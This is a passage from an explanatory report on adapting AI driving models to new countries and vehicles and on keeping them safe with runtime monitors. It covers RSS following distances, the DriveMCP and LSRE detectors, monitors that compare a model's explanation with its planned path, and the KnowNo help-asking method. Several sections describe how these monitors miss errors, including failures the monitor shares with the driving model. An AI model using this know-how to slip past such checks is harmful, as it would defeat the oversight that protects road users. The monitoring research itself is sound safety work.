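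EV Magazine reports that the model did worse in America at first, when it had no data from right-hand traffic. It improved fivefold after 100 hours of local data and 40-fold after a further 400, though it's unclear whether the 40-fold figure includes the earlier fivefold gain. Its new skills included handling four-way stops, turning right on red and merging from short motorway slip roads.

Neither article defines performance or gives a starting value, so readers can learn little about safety from the multiples. For example, if a human had to take over every kilometre on the first American drives, a human would still have to take over every 40 kilometres after a 40-fold improvement.

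Wayve also claims that its first drives in Germany went three times better than its first drives in America, and attributes this to varied data. A simpler explanation for at least part of the improvement is that Germans also drive on the right, and the model already had 500 hours of practice at that in America.

EVMagz reports that performance in Japan doubled within a month, with local recordings making up 1% of the data. One per cent of a very large dataset can still be a lot of driving. UKTN (2025) notes that Wayve used its own internal measure of performance. After later training on data that was 2% Japanese, Wayve claimed gains of 275% in Japan and 150% in Britain. The British gain suggests that the model had improved generally, so the Japanese data may explain only part of the gain in Japan.

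Wayve's *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025) describes a broader trial, in which one model drove in 90 cities for more than 10,000 hours under human supervision. Wayve had no earlier data from about 13 of the cities (14%). But its training data included London, the San Francisco Bay Area, Stuttgart and Tokyo, so a new city was often in a country the data already covered. The company did not publish a rate of human interventions for the trial. A later announcement on the website of Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan raises the total to more than 500 cities, with training data from over 70 countries.

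These results don't show how much Wayve's model learned from driving data and how much, if anything, it learned from text. Separating the two would require a control model without language pretraining, as it would for Senna-2 and DiMA. A useful test would compare how many hours of local driving data each version needs to learn a skill such as turning on red.

Bolt (2026), a European ride-hailing company, plans to use NVIDIA's driving software, the Alpamayo Stack, in Lucid cars in Madrid from 2027. The cars will first collect local driving data for development and validation, and Bolt and NVIDIA will adapt the software to European roads. Bolt hasn't said how much data this will take.

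### Moving the cameras or changing the vehicle

A model may still recognise a pedestrian perfectly after engineers move a camera, but misjudge the distance. On a flat road, a camera at height h sees a point on the ground at an angle θ below the horizon, and the distance is

d = h/tan θ

Suppose a model learned to drive a lorry with a camera 2.5 metres above the road, and engineers install it in a car with the camera at 1.5 metres. If a pedestrian is standing 50 metres ahead, the camera sees their feet at an angle θ below the horizontal, where tan θ is 1.5/50, or 0.03. If the model still uses the old height, it calculates the distance as 2.5/0.03, or about 83 metres, and the car would start braking too late. Engineers can avoid this by giving the model each camera's position as an input, but the model must be trained on several camera layouts to learn to use it.

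The form in which a model outputs its plan also affects how well the model transfers to other vehicles. With the front wheels turned 5°, a car with 2.8 metres between its axles follows a curve with a radius of 32 metres, while a lorry with 6 metres between its axles follows one of 69 metres. A model that learned to output steering angles for the car would take every bend too wide in the lorry. If the model outputs the curvature of the path instead, as Alpamayo does, software written for each vehicle can convert it into a steering angle.

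That software can't fix a plan that the lorry physically can't follow. From 80 km/h, a car braking at 6 metres per second squared stops in 41 metres, while a lorry braking at 4 needs 62. The planner has to account for this when choosing a gap or deciding whether to stop at an amber light.

Here too, the published evidence for vehicles comes mostly from companies. According to James, Wayve claims an eightfold improvement on a new type of car after 100 hours of data from it. Waabi, which develops self-driving lorries, claims that its system drove a new Volvo lorry well from the first mile with no new data or training, but it gives no failure rate in its announcement to support this. The two claims may be compatible, since Waabi's new lorry could have been more like its earlier vehicles than Wayve's new car was like Wayve's earlier ones.

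### Moving between robot bodies

Researchers began to pool robot data on a large scale with Open X-Embodiment in 2023. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes the dataset as recordings from 22 robots at 21 institutions, covering 527 skills, in a standard format. RT-1-X, a control model trained on the pooled data, beat the original method in four of five settings with little data. Where a robot had a lot of its own data, RT-1-X did no better than RT-1, the same kind of model trained for that robot alone.

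Even in a standard format, the same command can move two robots differently. *SPACE* (2026) trained a model to handle cloth using only demonstrations from one robot arm, a UR5, and then ran it on a different arm, an FR3. A version that had learned the UR5's control commands succeeded 0% of the time, because the FR3 kept stopping short. The SPACE version learned how far the hand should move in space, and a separate adapter converted each movement into commands for the FR3. This version succeeded 92% of the time, but without the adapter it never succeeded at any task.

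That is a very large effect from changing how a model expresses its actions, but the 92% comes from a single task. The two arms also do the same kind of job, so the result doesn't show that the method would work between an arm and, say, a walking robot. SPACE trained on data from both arms did better on all three tasks than a model trained on FR3 data alone.

Data from the robot itself usually still helps more. *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), which builds on π0.5, tested this on clearing a table. The researchers recorded 400 demonstrations, or 7.45 hours, on a UR5 and tested the model on another make of robot, an ARX. The UR5 data helped less than data from the ARX did, and its effect was similar to that of recordings of people doing the task. The ARX scored 25% with the human recordings and 65% with its own data.

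Transfer also gets harder as robots' bodies become less alike. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* reports tests of Google's models on tasks for which only another robot had supplied the data. Models trained on a single robot did badly, and adding other robots' data helped considerably. The humanoid robot, which had little data of its own, gained the most from the extra data. But it gained less than the other robots from Google's training method for aligning their movements, probably because its body was so different.

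A model can learn something about a task from video that has no record of robot commands. In *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026), 10 to 20 minutes of video of another robot or a person improved a robot's progress on tasks it had not seen, though success rates remained moderate. *Cross-Embodiment Transfer via Behavior-Aligned Representations* (2026) describes earlier results on transfer between robots as mixed. It studies models that predict a shared description, such as a sentence or the path of the hand drawn on the image, alongside the action. Language could help most with this description, because a sentence such as "Move the cup to the sink" is correct for any arm, even though the joint movements that carry it out depend on the arm.

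### Which safety evidence still counts

Wayve has tested in London since 2018, but its public service with Uber started there in September 2026 with a safety driver in every car, according to Free Press Journal's *Wayve, Uber Launch London's 1st Self-Driving Taxis With Human Safety Drivers* (2026). The company's vice president of operations told CNN that the supervised rides would help to build a safety case before the safety drivers leave (Ziady, 2026, *Uber and Wayve team up to launch driverless cars in London*). That case is still needed despite the claims about 500 cities, because supervised driving in many cities shows that a model can often cope but doesn't show how rarely it fails in any one of them.

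Evidence from the first system counts for the second only as far as the thing it tested has stayed the same.

| Evidence from the first system | Value for the second |
|---|---|
| Tests of the computer, brakes and backup power | Still counts if the parts and operating conditions are the same |
| Tests that a rule monitor evaluates its formulas correctly | Still counts for the software, but a lawyer has to approve new formulas |
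| Tests that the model recognises people and signs | Counts in part, but needs repeating with the new cameras and local signs |
| Tests of braking and steering | Counts only for a vehicle with the same dynamics |
| Distance driven without a serious failure | Counts only for situations that are alike in both places |
| Known failures | Counts in full as a list of things to test again |

Bad test results are a better guide to how a model will behave in a new setting than good ones. If a model obeyed passers-by in orange jackets in California, its developer should assume that it will do so in Britain until tests show otherwise. A model that never made this mistake in California might still misclassify people in British work clothes.

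The overall failure rate R in a new country is an average over kinds of situation,

R = Σ wᵢrᵢ

where wᵢ is the share of the distance driven in each kind and rᵢ is its failure rate. Suppose a car moves from Germany to Austria with a record of one serious failure per million kilometres, and 2% of the distance in Austria involves rules or road layouts that differ. If the car fails 50 times per million kilometres in that 2%, the overall rate is 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 50, or 1.98. A small unfamiliar share has doubled the risk.

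To rule out a rate of 50 failures per million kilometres with 95% confidence, the car has to drive about 60,000 kilometres in the changed situations without a failure. Ordinary driving in Austria would take 3 million kilometres to include that much, so it makes sense to seek out those situations or simulate them. A Californian driving record is much less useful for a move to Britain than the German record is for a move to Austria. An emergency swerve can happen anywhere, so nearly every kilometre in Britain counts as a changed situation.

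This calculation also assumes that the driving model is unchanged. A developer that trains the model on 500 hours of local data needs to repeat the earlier tests on the new version, and needs to do so in the first country too if cars there receive the same update.

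## Limiting harm when the model is wrong on the road

A driving model that has passed every test will still encounter situations that nobody tested, and some of its plans there will be wrong. Engineers can limit the harm by adding a much simpler component that checks each plan while the car is driving and can overrule it. This component only has to detect dangerous plans and switch to a safer action, so it doesn't need to drive well.

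### A simple controller that can overrule the model

This design is usually called the Simplex architecture. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) lists its parts: a high-performance learned controller, a monitor, a verified safe controller, and a mechanism that switches between the two controllers. In a car, the learned controller might be a VLA, and the safe one a short program that brakes while staying in lane. Engineers can prove a good deal about such a program, but very little about a network with ten billion parameters. If the system always switches to the safe controller in time, those proofs hold for the car whatever the network outputs.

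The monitor needs its own sensing. If it gets its list of road users from the VLM and the VLM misses a cyclist, the monitor will approve a path through the cyclist. Lidar or radar with separate detection software avoids this.

The car also needs a safe fallback. Stopping in lane is reasonable on most city streets, but it is dangerous on a railway crossing or in the fast lane of a motorway. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites methods that check, before a manoeuvre, whether a fallback would still be possible. A monitor could use such a check to approve a plan only if the car could follow its first moments and then stop safely. If the next plan fails the check, the car carries out the stop that the monitor has already approved.

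Finally, the monitor needs time to work. At 50 km/h, a car that must brake firmly for an obstacle 30 metres ahead has only about one second to detect the obstacle, check the plan and switch controllers before braking.

### The safe distance to the car ahead

The best-known check of this kind is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) developed at Mobileye and described in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. RSS turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into formulas. It aims to ensure that the car never causes an accident. It doesn't guarantee that the car will never be in one, because a car with traffic on all sides can do nothing if a neighbouring car swerves into it.

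For a car following another in the same direction, the minimum safe gap is

d_min = max(0, v_r·ρ + ½·a_acc·ρ² + (v_r + a_acc·ρ)²/(2·a_rear) − v_f²/(2·a_front))

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes that the front car brakes at up to a_front, and that the rear car accelerates at up to a_acc during the response time and then brakes at a_rear or harder.

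Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second, the maximum acceleration is 3 metres per second squared, the rear car brakes at 4 and the front car at 8. The table gives each part of the sum in metres.

| Part of the formula | Response time 0.5 s | Response time 1.5 s |
|---|---|---|
| Distance at the starting speed during the response | 10.0 | 30.0 |
| Extra distance from accelerating | 0.4 | 3.4 |
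| Rear car's braking distance | 57.8 | 75.0 |
| Front car's braking distance (subtracted) | −25.0 | −25.0 |
| Minimum gap | 43.2 | 83.4 |

One more second of response time nearly doubles the gap. At this speed a car takes more than four seconds to cover 83 metres, and in busy traffic other drivers would keep moving into the space.

When the gap falls below the minimum, the rear car must keep within the acceleration limit for the response time, then brake at 4 m/s² or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The proof that this prevents a rear-end collision works by induction. The car starts with a safe gap. When the gap becomes unsafe, the car still has just enough room for the required response, so it reaches another safe state without a collision, and the same argument applies from there. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) proves the same-lane rule with KeYmaera X, a program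 for checking such proofs, and extends the result to code that runs in simulation.

The proof depends on the assumed numbers. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8 m/s², it stops in 20 metres instead of 25, and the rear car needs a gap of 48.2 metres. With a gap of 43.2 metres, the cars could collide. Assuming that the front car could stop instantly would cover every case, but it would raise the gap to 68.2 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to set these values.

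### A safe distance and the wrong sign

RSS detects when a car follows too closely, whatever the reason. If a VLA plans to narrow the gap behind a lorry to 30 metres while travelling at 20 metres per second, the plan fails the check even if the model's explanation sounds sensible, because the check uses only positions and speeds.

The following-distance formula can't detect that a car has misread a sign. A model that mistakes a Japanese stop sign for a give-way sign may roll through an empty junction while keeping a safe distance from other vehicles. RSS does have rules for junctions, but they depend on which road has priority, which another part of the system has to supply. If that information comes from the misread sign, the check will treat the car as having priority when it doesn't. RSS also requires a car to avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another. This rule may still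 prevent a crash, but it won't correct the misreading.

In *DriveMCP*, Nadiri, Cina and Rad (2026) measured a similar failure in simulation. In their driver-assistance system, a VLM reads speed limits and clues about the country, while separate programs look up the local traffic code, estimate the road's grip and read the vehicle's fault codes. An arbiter then filters the suggested action. It calculates the time to a collision and a simplified RSS gap, and lets the system intervene only if the gap is too short and intervening scores better than a warning by a set margin. Otherwise the system only advises the driver.

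On simulated routes that cross a border, the VLM alone led to 0.9 traffic violations per 10 kilometres. Adding the other programs reduced this to 0.3. Adding the arbiter reduced it to 0.2, but with only ten runs, the drop from 0.3 to 0.2 could be chance. When Nadiri and colleagues corrupted 10% of the speed-limit readings with the arbiter still running, violations tripled to 0.6, because the arbiter checks distances and cannot detect a wrong speed limit.

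The arbiter added about 0.04 seconds, bringing the total time between detecting an event and giving advice to 0.31 seconds. In tests with variable speed limits, the system intervened 1.8 times per 10 kilometres, and 8% of those interventions were false alarms. With the margin at zero, it intervened 3.2 times per 10 kilometres, and 18% of the interventions were false alarms. The paper gives no detection rate for the arbiter.

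The intervention figures also conflict with the published formulas. With the printed constants, the advantage of intervening over warning is

U_act − U_speak = 0.4r − 0.55

where r is the risk score, which can't exceed 1. The advantage is therefore never above −0.15, but the arbiter requires more than 0.2, so it could never intervene at all. The software that produced the results must differ from the description. Nadiri and colleagues present the arbiter as a research prototype and not as a certified safety controller.

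### Condensing a VLM's judgement into a fast detector

Catching a wrong-sign mistake takes some knowledge of what signs and situations mean, and a VLM with this knowledge may take seconds to answer. *LSRE* (Cheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses the VLM only during training. The VLM labels one frame per second of simulated driving as risky or not under rules such as stopping for a school bus. A small classifier learns to reproduce these labels from the internal state of a world model, a network that predicts how a scene will develop. Only the small networks run in the car, and they can also estimate the risk over the next five seconds.

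The tests covered emergency vehicles approaching from behind, roadworks and stopped school buses. In familiar kinds of scene, LSRE flagged 94% of the risky frames, and a VLM that judged every frame flagged 90%. In scenes with a different layout and appearance, with only ten training clips for each, LSRE flagged 87% overall but only 77% at roadworks. It gave at least one alarm in 99.8% of the hazardous events. Its typical delay was 9.4 milliseconds, while the VLM took 2.9 seconds through a cloud service.

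Cheng and colleagues also report that the alarm came 2.5 seconds before the hazard on average, and 3.3 seconds before it at roadworks. The roadworks figure may reflect the choice of test clips more than foresight. Each clip lasts ten seconds, of which only about 3.8 are safe on average. If the warning times came from the same clips, the alarm at roadworks usually started almost as soon as the clip did, so it may have been responding to the presence of roadworks, whether or not they were in the car's way.

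In 30 minutes of ordinary simulated driving, LSRE wrongly flagged 8.3% of frames. The team reduced this to 0.98% by using separate thresholds for starting and ending an alarm, so that small fluctuations don't switch it on and off. That is still about 18 seconds of false alarms, which is too much for a system that brakes hard at every alarm. A more demanding test would include school buses driving normally and roadworks on the far side of the road. The team hasn't yet connected the alarm to a fallback, so the experiments don't show whether the warnings would prevent a crash.

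### Comparing the explanation with the path

A monitor can also look for a plan that contradicts the model's own explanation. A mismatch can be a sign that something has gone wrong even if the explanation didn't cause the path. The editing experiments on Alpamayo-1.5 suggest that the explanation's effect on the path is weak.

In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) collected 150 explanations with their trajectories from Alpamayo 1.5 in simulation. Two of the researchers first judged the explanations without using the trajectories, and found a third of them unreliable. Most of these described something the images didn't support, such as a vehicle "directly ahead" that was really in the next lane. Of the 100 trajectories with reliable explanations, 26 didn't carry out the stated manoeuvre. Seven of those 26 were unsafe, compared with two of the other 74.

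The simplest monitor turns both the text and the trajectory into fixed labels, such as "turn left", and compares them. A second version gives the text and the planned positions to a language model, which scores how well they match. A third, lane-aware version also gives the model the car's distance from the centre of its lane. This solves the problem of bends in the road, which made the earlier left-or-right test of Alpamayo hard to interpret. In one scene, the text describes a nudge to the left around a bin, but the path ends 6.6 metres to the right of the car's original heading because the road bends right. Relative to the lane, the car does move left, from 0.96 metres right of centre to 0.54 metres left of it.

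| Monitor | Mismatches found (of 26) | False alarms (of 74) | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed labels | 9 | 13 | 0.002 s |
| Claude Opus 5.5, positions only | 18 | 15 | Not measured |
| Claude Opus 5.5, lane-aware | 21 | 4 | Not measured |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, lane-aware | 21 | 7 | 3.75 s |
| Qwen3.5-4B, lane-aware | 23 | 16 | 30.5 s |
| Jev 1.14, lane-aware | 23 | 22 | 0.10 s |

Jev is fast because it outputs a probability for each possible score instead of writing text. The slower models couldn't protect a car in traffic, because with a response time of 3.75 seconds, the RSS example above would require a gap of 193 metres.

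False alarms are the bigger obstacle for Jev, the fast checker. It raised an alarm on 30% of the matching pairs, and Alpamayo makes about ten plans a second, so a car would get about three false alarms every second. Ordinary driving may produce fewer, because the test scenes were deliberately varied. With Qwen, waiting for two alarms in a row raised the share of alarms that were correct from 58% to 88%, but lowered the share of mismatches found from 88% to 60%.

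All four lane-aware versions of the monitor flagged seven of the nine unsafe trajectories, along with between 18 and 38 of the 91 safe ones. The other two unsafe trajectories matched their explanations, so even a perfect version of this monitor would miss them. Yu and colleagues suggest keeping disruptive responses, such as a fallback manoeuvre, for the clearest mismatches and using weaker alarms only to mark plans for later review.

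These results also leave out the 50 unreliable explanations, which people removed by hand. Eight of the 17 unsafe trajectories in the whole set belonged to that group. Nobody would be there to remove them on the road, so a working version first needs an automatic way to detect unreliable explanations.

### Asking a person for help

A robot that is moving slowly or standing still can also ask for help when it is uncertain. Deciding when to ask is difficult because a language model can be confident and wrong. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit et al., 2023) addresses this with KnowNo, a method from Princeton University and Google DeepMind that uses a statistical technique called conformal prediction.

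Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. KnowNo works as follows:

1. A language model writes four possible actions, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a probability.
2. Beforehand, people have labelled the correct option in N calibration cases. Each case gets a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct option, so a high score means that the model did badly.
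3. The developer chooses an acceptable failure rate ε. The software sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one at position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. This score is the threshold q.
4. In a new case, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − q. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

With 400 calibration cases and ε = 0.15, the threshold is the 341st score. If that score is 0.90, the robot keeps every option with a probability of 0.10 or more. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.65 and the metal bowl 0.25, both remain, so the robot asks which bowl to use.

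If a new case comes from the same distribution as the calibration cases, the probability that the kept options include the correct one is at least 1 − ε. This probability is an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have collected, so it could be lower for a particular set. Ren and colleagues therefore use a slightly stricter threshold. Their guarantee is that, with 99% probability over the choice of calibration set, the robot completes at least a share 1 − ε of new tasks from the same distribution. The guarantee also requires that the person answers correctly, the text given to the model fully describes the relevant objects, and the robot can carry out the action it chooses.

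The kitchen experiment shows why the last condition matters. The robot chose a correct plan in 87% of trials, against a target of 85%, but completed only 76% of the tasks. It asked for help in 67% of trials, compared with 81% for a simpler method with the same share of correct plans. Without help, it completed 51% of the tasks. The guarantee still holds with a worse language model, but the robot asks more often. With GPT-3.5, tested without the physical robot, the rate of asking rose to 86%.

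The requirement that new cases resemble the calibration cases is the hardest to meet. A robot calibrated in one office kitchen has no guarantee in a family home, and a car calibrated in California has none in Britain. The guarantee is also an average over tasks, so if 5% of tasks involve a metal bowl, the robot could get all of these wrong and still meet a target of 85%.

For driving, a failure rate of 15% is far too high, and a lower one requires more data. The threshold exists only if the number of labelled cases, N, is at least 1/ε − 1, where ε is the failure rate, so a rate of one in 10,000 needs at least 9,999 cases. A car at speed also can't wait for an answer, so asking suits a car that has already stopped, such as one at a red light where somebody in an orange vest is waving it through.

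### When the model and its monitor make the same mistake

LSRE learns from a VLM's labels, DriveMCP takes its speed limits from a VLM, and the better versions of the *Drive the Thoughts* monitor use a language model as the judge. If the driving model comes from a similar VLM, the monitor may fail in the same scenes. For example, both may mistake a passer-by in an orange jacket for a flagger.

A small calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose the driving model makes a dangerous plan in one scene out of 1,000, and the monitor misses one dangerous plan in 100. If their errors are independent, a dangerous plan gets through in one scene out of 100,000. Now suppose that in a tenth of the driving model's failures, the monitor makes the same mistake for the same reason. The rate becomes

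0.001 × (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.000109

or about 11 in 100,000. A small overlap has made the combination 11 times worse, although the monitor's score on unrelated errors hasn't changed.

None of the three papers measures how often a driving model and its monitor fail together, but *Drive the Thoughts* includes a small example of two monitors sharing an error. A car that was supposed to keep its distance sped up slightly, which people judged to be safe. Both the positions-only and the lane-aware monitor raised a false alarm when they used Qwen as the judge. Neither monitor had the distance to the car ahead, so the lane data didn't help.

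A second VLM from another company offers only partial protection, because both models may have learned from much of the same web data, and text in a scene can mislead any model that reads it. A different source of information protects better. Lidar doesn't read text, so the wording on a sign can't mislead it. A map that lists stop signs and speed limits can reveal that a model has misread a sign, but not at roadworks too new to be on the map.

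Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues require at least two independent sensing subsystems for detecting any object. They argue that this reduces the driving data needed to support a rate of one fatality per billion hours from about a billion hours to around 100,000. If the subsystems share errors, more data would be needed, so developers have to measure independence instead of assuming it.

To measure it, a developer can collect scenes in which the driving model made a dangerous plan, run the monitor on them, and compare the result with the monitor's score on dangerous plans that engineers wrote by hand. In the calculation above, the monitor would miss 1% of the handwritten plans and 11% of the model's own.

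## Testing the whole system and making the safety case

A driving model and its monitor can each pass their own tests and still fail in the same scene, so the developer also has to test the complete vehicle. The results have to support a decision about whether the car may drive on public roads with nobody at the wheel.

### Recordings, simulators, tracks and roads

| Test | What it can show | What it leaves open |
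|---|---|---|
| Open-loop test on recordings | Whether the plan is sensible in thousands of real scenes | What happens once the car acts on the plan |
| Closed-loop simulation | Whether errors build up, and how the car handles scenes too dangerous to stage | Whether real sensors, brakes and people behave like the simulated ones |
| Closed track | Whether the real car detects a real paddle and stops in time | What happens in scenes that nobody thought to stage |
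| Supervised road driving | How the car copes with ordinary traffic and some surprises | What would have happened if the safety driver hadn't taken over |

On a track, engineers can repeat the same drive toward a flagger at dusk, with the paddle half turned, as often as they like. They can also use track runs to check the simulator. If the real car stops 2 metres before the paddle and the simulated car stops 5 metres before it, the simulator isn't accurate enough to test close stops.

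Supervised road driving exposes the car to the real mix of situations, but the safety driver's interventions hide the most important outcome, which is whether the car would have crashed. Engineers usually simulate the seconds after an intervention to find out, so part of the road result depends on the simulator too. Road tests also reveal faults that a trajectory score misses. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* reports on a TechCrunch investigation into dozens of injuries among Waymo and Zoox test drivers in 2025. The most common cause was sudden braking, often for debris that wasn't there.

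### How well benchmark scores predict driving

NAVSIM, a benchmark from 2024 that many driving-VLA papers use, falls between an open-loop and a closed-loop test. The model sees a recorded scene once and plans four seconds of driving. Software then simulates the car following that plan while everyone else repeats their recorded movements. The original score is

score = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C)/12

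NC is 1 if the car causes no collision, and DAC is 1 if it stays on the drivable area. EP is the car's progress relative to a reference planner's. TTC is 1 if the car never comes too close to a collision, and C is 1 if the ride is comfortable.

Suppose a flagger holds up a STOP paddle at an empty junction. A car that ignores the paddle and drives on gets full marks on every term and scores 1. A car that stops may cover only a fifth of the reference planner's distance, which gives it a score of (5 × 0.2 + 5 + 2)/12, or 0.67. The car that disobeys scores higher because none of the terms cover obeying a paddle.

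The second version of NAVSIM adds checks for traffic lights and some other rules. It also cancels a penalty if the recorded human driver broke the same rule, which is sensible when a worker waves traffic past a red light. But in that case, a model that failed to detect the red light gets the same credit as one that correctly interpreted the worker's gesture.

*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) compared scores from the second version of NAVSIM, which also tests the car from positions near its planned path, with results from a closed-loop simulator. The scores accounted for about 80% of the variation between planners, compared with about 70% for the best earlier open-loop method. That is a fairly strong link across a wide range of planners, but it doesn't justify ranking two good planners whose scores are a point apart. The paper didn't compare the scores with crashes on the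 road.

Plain trajectory error predicts how well a model drives much less well. *Bench2Drive* (2024) runs models in the CARLA simulator on 220 short routes, five for each of 44 kinds of situation, such as a car cutting in. UniAD had an average open-loop error of 0.73 metres and a driving score of about 46 out of 100. DriveAdapter had a larger error, 1.01 metres, but a much better driving score, about 64.

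These benchmarks are useful for rejecting weak models early. Nobody has published evidence that a score on either one corresponds to a particular crash rate on real roads, so a safety case can't use the score in place of that rate.

### Counting miles without a failure

The 3/n limit that applies to test scenes also applies to miles. If a car fails with probability p in each of n independent trials, the 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean record would be only 5% likely:

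(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

American drivers average slightly more than one death per 100 million miles. If each mile is treated as a trial, showing that a self-driving system has a rate below one death per 100 million miles takes about 300 million miles without a death. One death raises the requirement to about 474 million miles, and two raise it to about 630 million.

Even a car that is safe enough will often fail this test. If its true rate is half a death per 100 million miles, the expected number of deaths over 300 million miles is 1.5, and the probability of none is e^(−1.5), or 22%.

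A short record without crashes is weak evidence of safety. Potter reports in *Tesla Robotaxi Pushes Through Austin Bollards* that Tesla claims its robotaxis drove more than 380,000 miles unsupervised with "zero notable incidents". It isn't clear what counts as notable, and Tesla has filed 22 incident reports with federal regulators. Even if none of the cars had a crash serious enough to involve the police, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of such crashes would be 3/380,000, or 7.9 per million miles, which is nearly twice the human rate in the study below.

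Crashes are far more common than deaths, so researchers can compare crash rates after fewer miles. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded American research body, compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in four cities from 2021 to 2024. The institute's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives 64 police-reportable crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. Smart Cities Dive gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people, a 68% reduction. Allowing only for chance in the count of 64 crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 60% to 76%.

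The results behind this average differ widely between cities. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo had driven little, it was 4% higher. Across all four cities, injury crashes were 81% less frequent.

The main difficulty was that companies must report minor incidents that people would never mention to the police. Researchers read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it, and they kept only 22% of 736 crashes across all the companies. They may have kept too many or too few. But IIHS estimates that about half of all human crashes go unreported, so the comparison probably understates Waymo's advantage. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often than human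 drivers did. Other drivers also ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40% less often, so sudden braking apparently did not cause a large increase in rear-end crashes.

This is good evidence that Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers on those roads in those years. It is weaker evidence about deaths, which were too rare to compare, and it doesn't apply to Waymo's competitors. Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, but its competitors don't, so nobody outside those companies can calculate their crash rates.

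The 3/n formula also assumes independent trials. According to the freeway recall filing at NHTSA, seven Waymo vehicles drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May 2026. They had the same design and may have encountered the same roadworks, so the seven errors are closer to one failure than to seven. For the same reason, seven correct passes through one site would add little more evidence than one pass would.

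### What an update does to the record

Miles recorded before a software update were driven by a different program, so they cannot reveal faults that the update introduces. Waymo's school-bus recall involved such a fault. Its cars had long had a feature for getting out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. In its filing with NHTSA, Waymo traced the fault to a release of 20 August 2025 that changed how the software predicts what other road users intend. After this change, the software could classify a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and the car could drive on while the bus's red lights were still flashing.

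Waymo identified the first known case on 22 September through its own monitoring after release. Its engineers found the cause in October, but the last affected car did not get a fix until 17 November, eight weeks after the first known case. Police issued 12 citations in between.

A developer who restarted the mile count with every release would never finish it. Suppose a fleet drives 10 million miles a month and gets a new release every two months. Each release then drives 20 million miles, and even with no deaths, the upper limit on the death rate is 15 per 100 million miles.

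Test miles driven before a software update still have some value, because an update to the roadworks software should not change how hard the brakes work. But in a vision-language-action model (VLA), perception and planning share parameters, so training the car on roadworks might also change its response to a pedestrian. The developer can run both versions on a fixed set of scenes that includes every past failure, and have people examine each scene in which the action changed. Releasing the update gradually limits how many cars receive a fault that the tests missed. These measures make it more reasonable to rely on the old miles, but nobody has a reliable formula for how many of them to count.

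### Why a proof cannot replace the tests

A mathematical proof can cover every input in a defined set, including inputs nobody tested. Engineers have proofs like this for simple rules, such as keeping a safe following distance, but they face two obstacles with large neural networks.

One difficulty in proving limits on a neural network's output is the network's size. Suppose two neurons both output the distance to a pedestrian, somewhere between 10 and 12 metres, and a later neuron subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0, but a simple method that calculates each neuron's range separately gets −2 to 2. Over dozens of layers, such ranges can become so wide that the method can't rule out any steering angle.

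More exact methods keep track of which neurons are switched on. With k on-off neurons there are up to 2ᵏ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons. An efficient search avoids checking most of them, and in 2017 a team at Stanford proved useful properties of 300-neuron networks designed to prevent aircraft collisions. The backbone of Alpamayo 2 Super is far larger, with 32 billion parameters.

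Somebody also has to define the set of inputs that a proof covers, and faster computers would not remove this obstacle. The aircraft networks took a few numbers, such as distance and speed, so "every aircraft within 5 kilometres" has an exact meaning. A driving model takes millions of pixels, and there is no formula for "every image of a flagger holding a STOP paddle". Proofs about image networks therefore usually cover small changes to a single picture, such as making each pixel slightly brighter or darker, which leaves out the same flagger seen from the next lane.

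Proofs about the simpler parts of the car, such as a run-time monitor, are still useful, but they depend on correct information about the scene, and no proof covers the network that supplies it.

### A safety case for temporary signs

A safety case divides a claim into smaller claims until there is evidence for each one. "The vehicle obeys temporary signs" is too vague to test. A better version would be that the vehicle responds lawfully to at least 99.9% of the temporary signs, cones and flaggers that apply to it on the freeways and city streets of one named state. The 99.9% is only an example, and the developer would have to justify the figure by the harm an error could cause.

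| Sub-claim | Evidence it needs | Weakest link |
|---|---|---|
| The list of signs and duties is correct | A lawyer's approval, and a comparison with photographs of real roadworks | Handwritten signs and badly placed cones |
| The car detects the sign in time | Detection distances by day, at night, in rain and with the sign partly hidden | A sign that the car missed may leave no trace in its logs |
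| The car knows what the sign means and which lane it covers | Paired, unpublished scenes, run on the compressed model that is in the car | Loss of rare knowledge during fine-tuning |
| The path obeys the sign | Simulation and track runs in which only the sign changes | Another goal that outranks the sign |
| If the car gets it wrong, it stops or gets help before anyone is hurt | Deliberate faults on a track, and a measure of errors that the model and monitor share | A monitor that can't read signs, or a remote assistant who answers wrongly |
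| The claim remains true after release | Fleet logs compared with road agencies' lists of closures, after every update | Emergency works that are on no list |

The model's explanation that it is stopping for a sign can serve as evidence for the fourth sub-claim only if tests that edit the explanation have shown that it affects the path.

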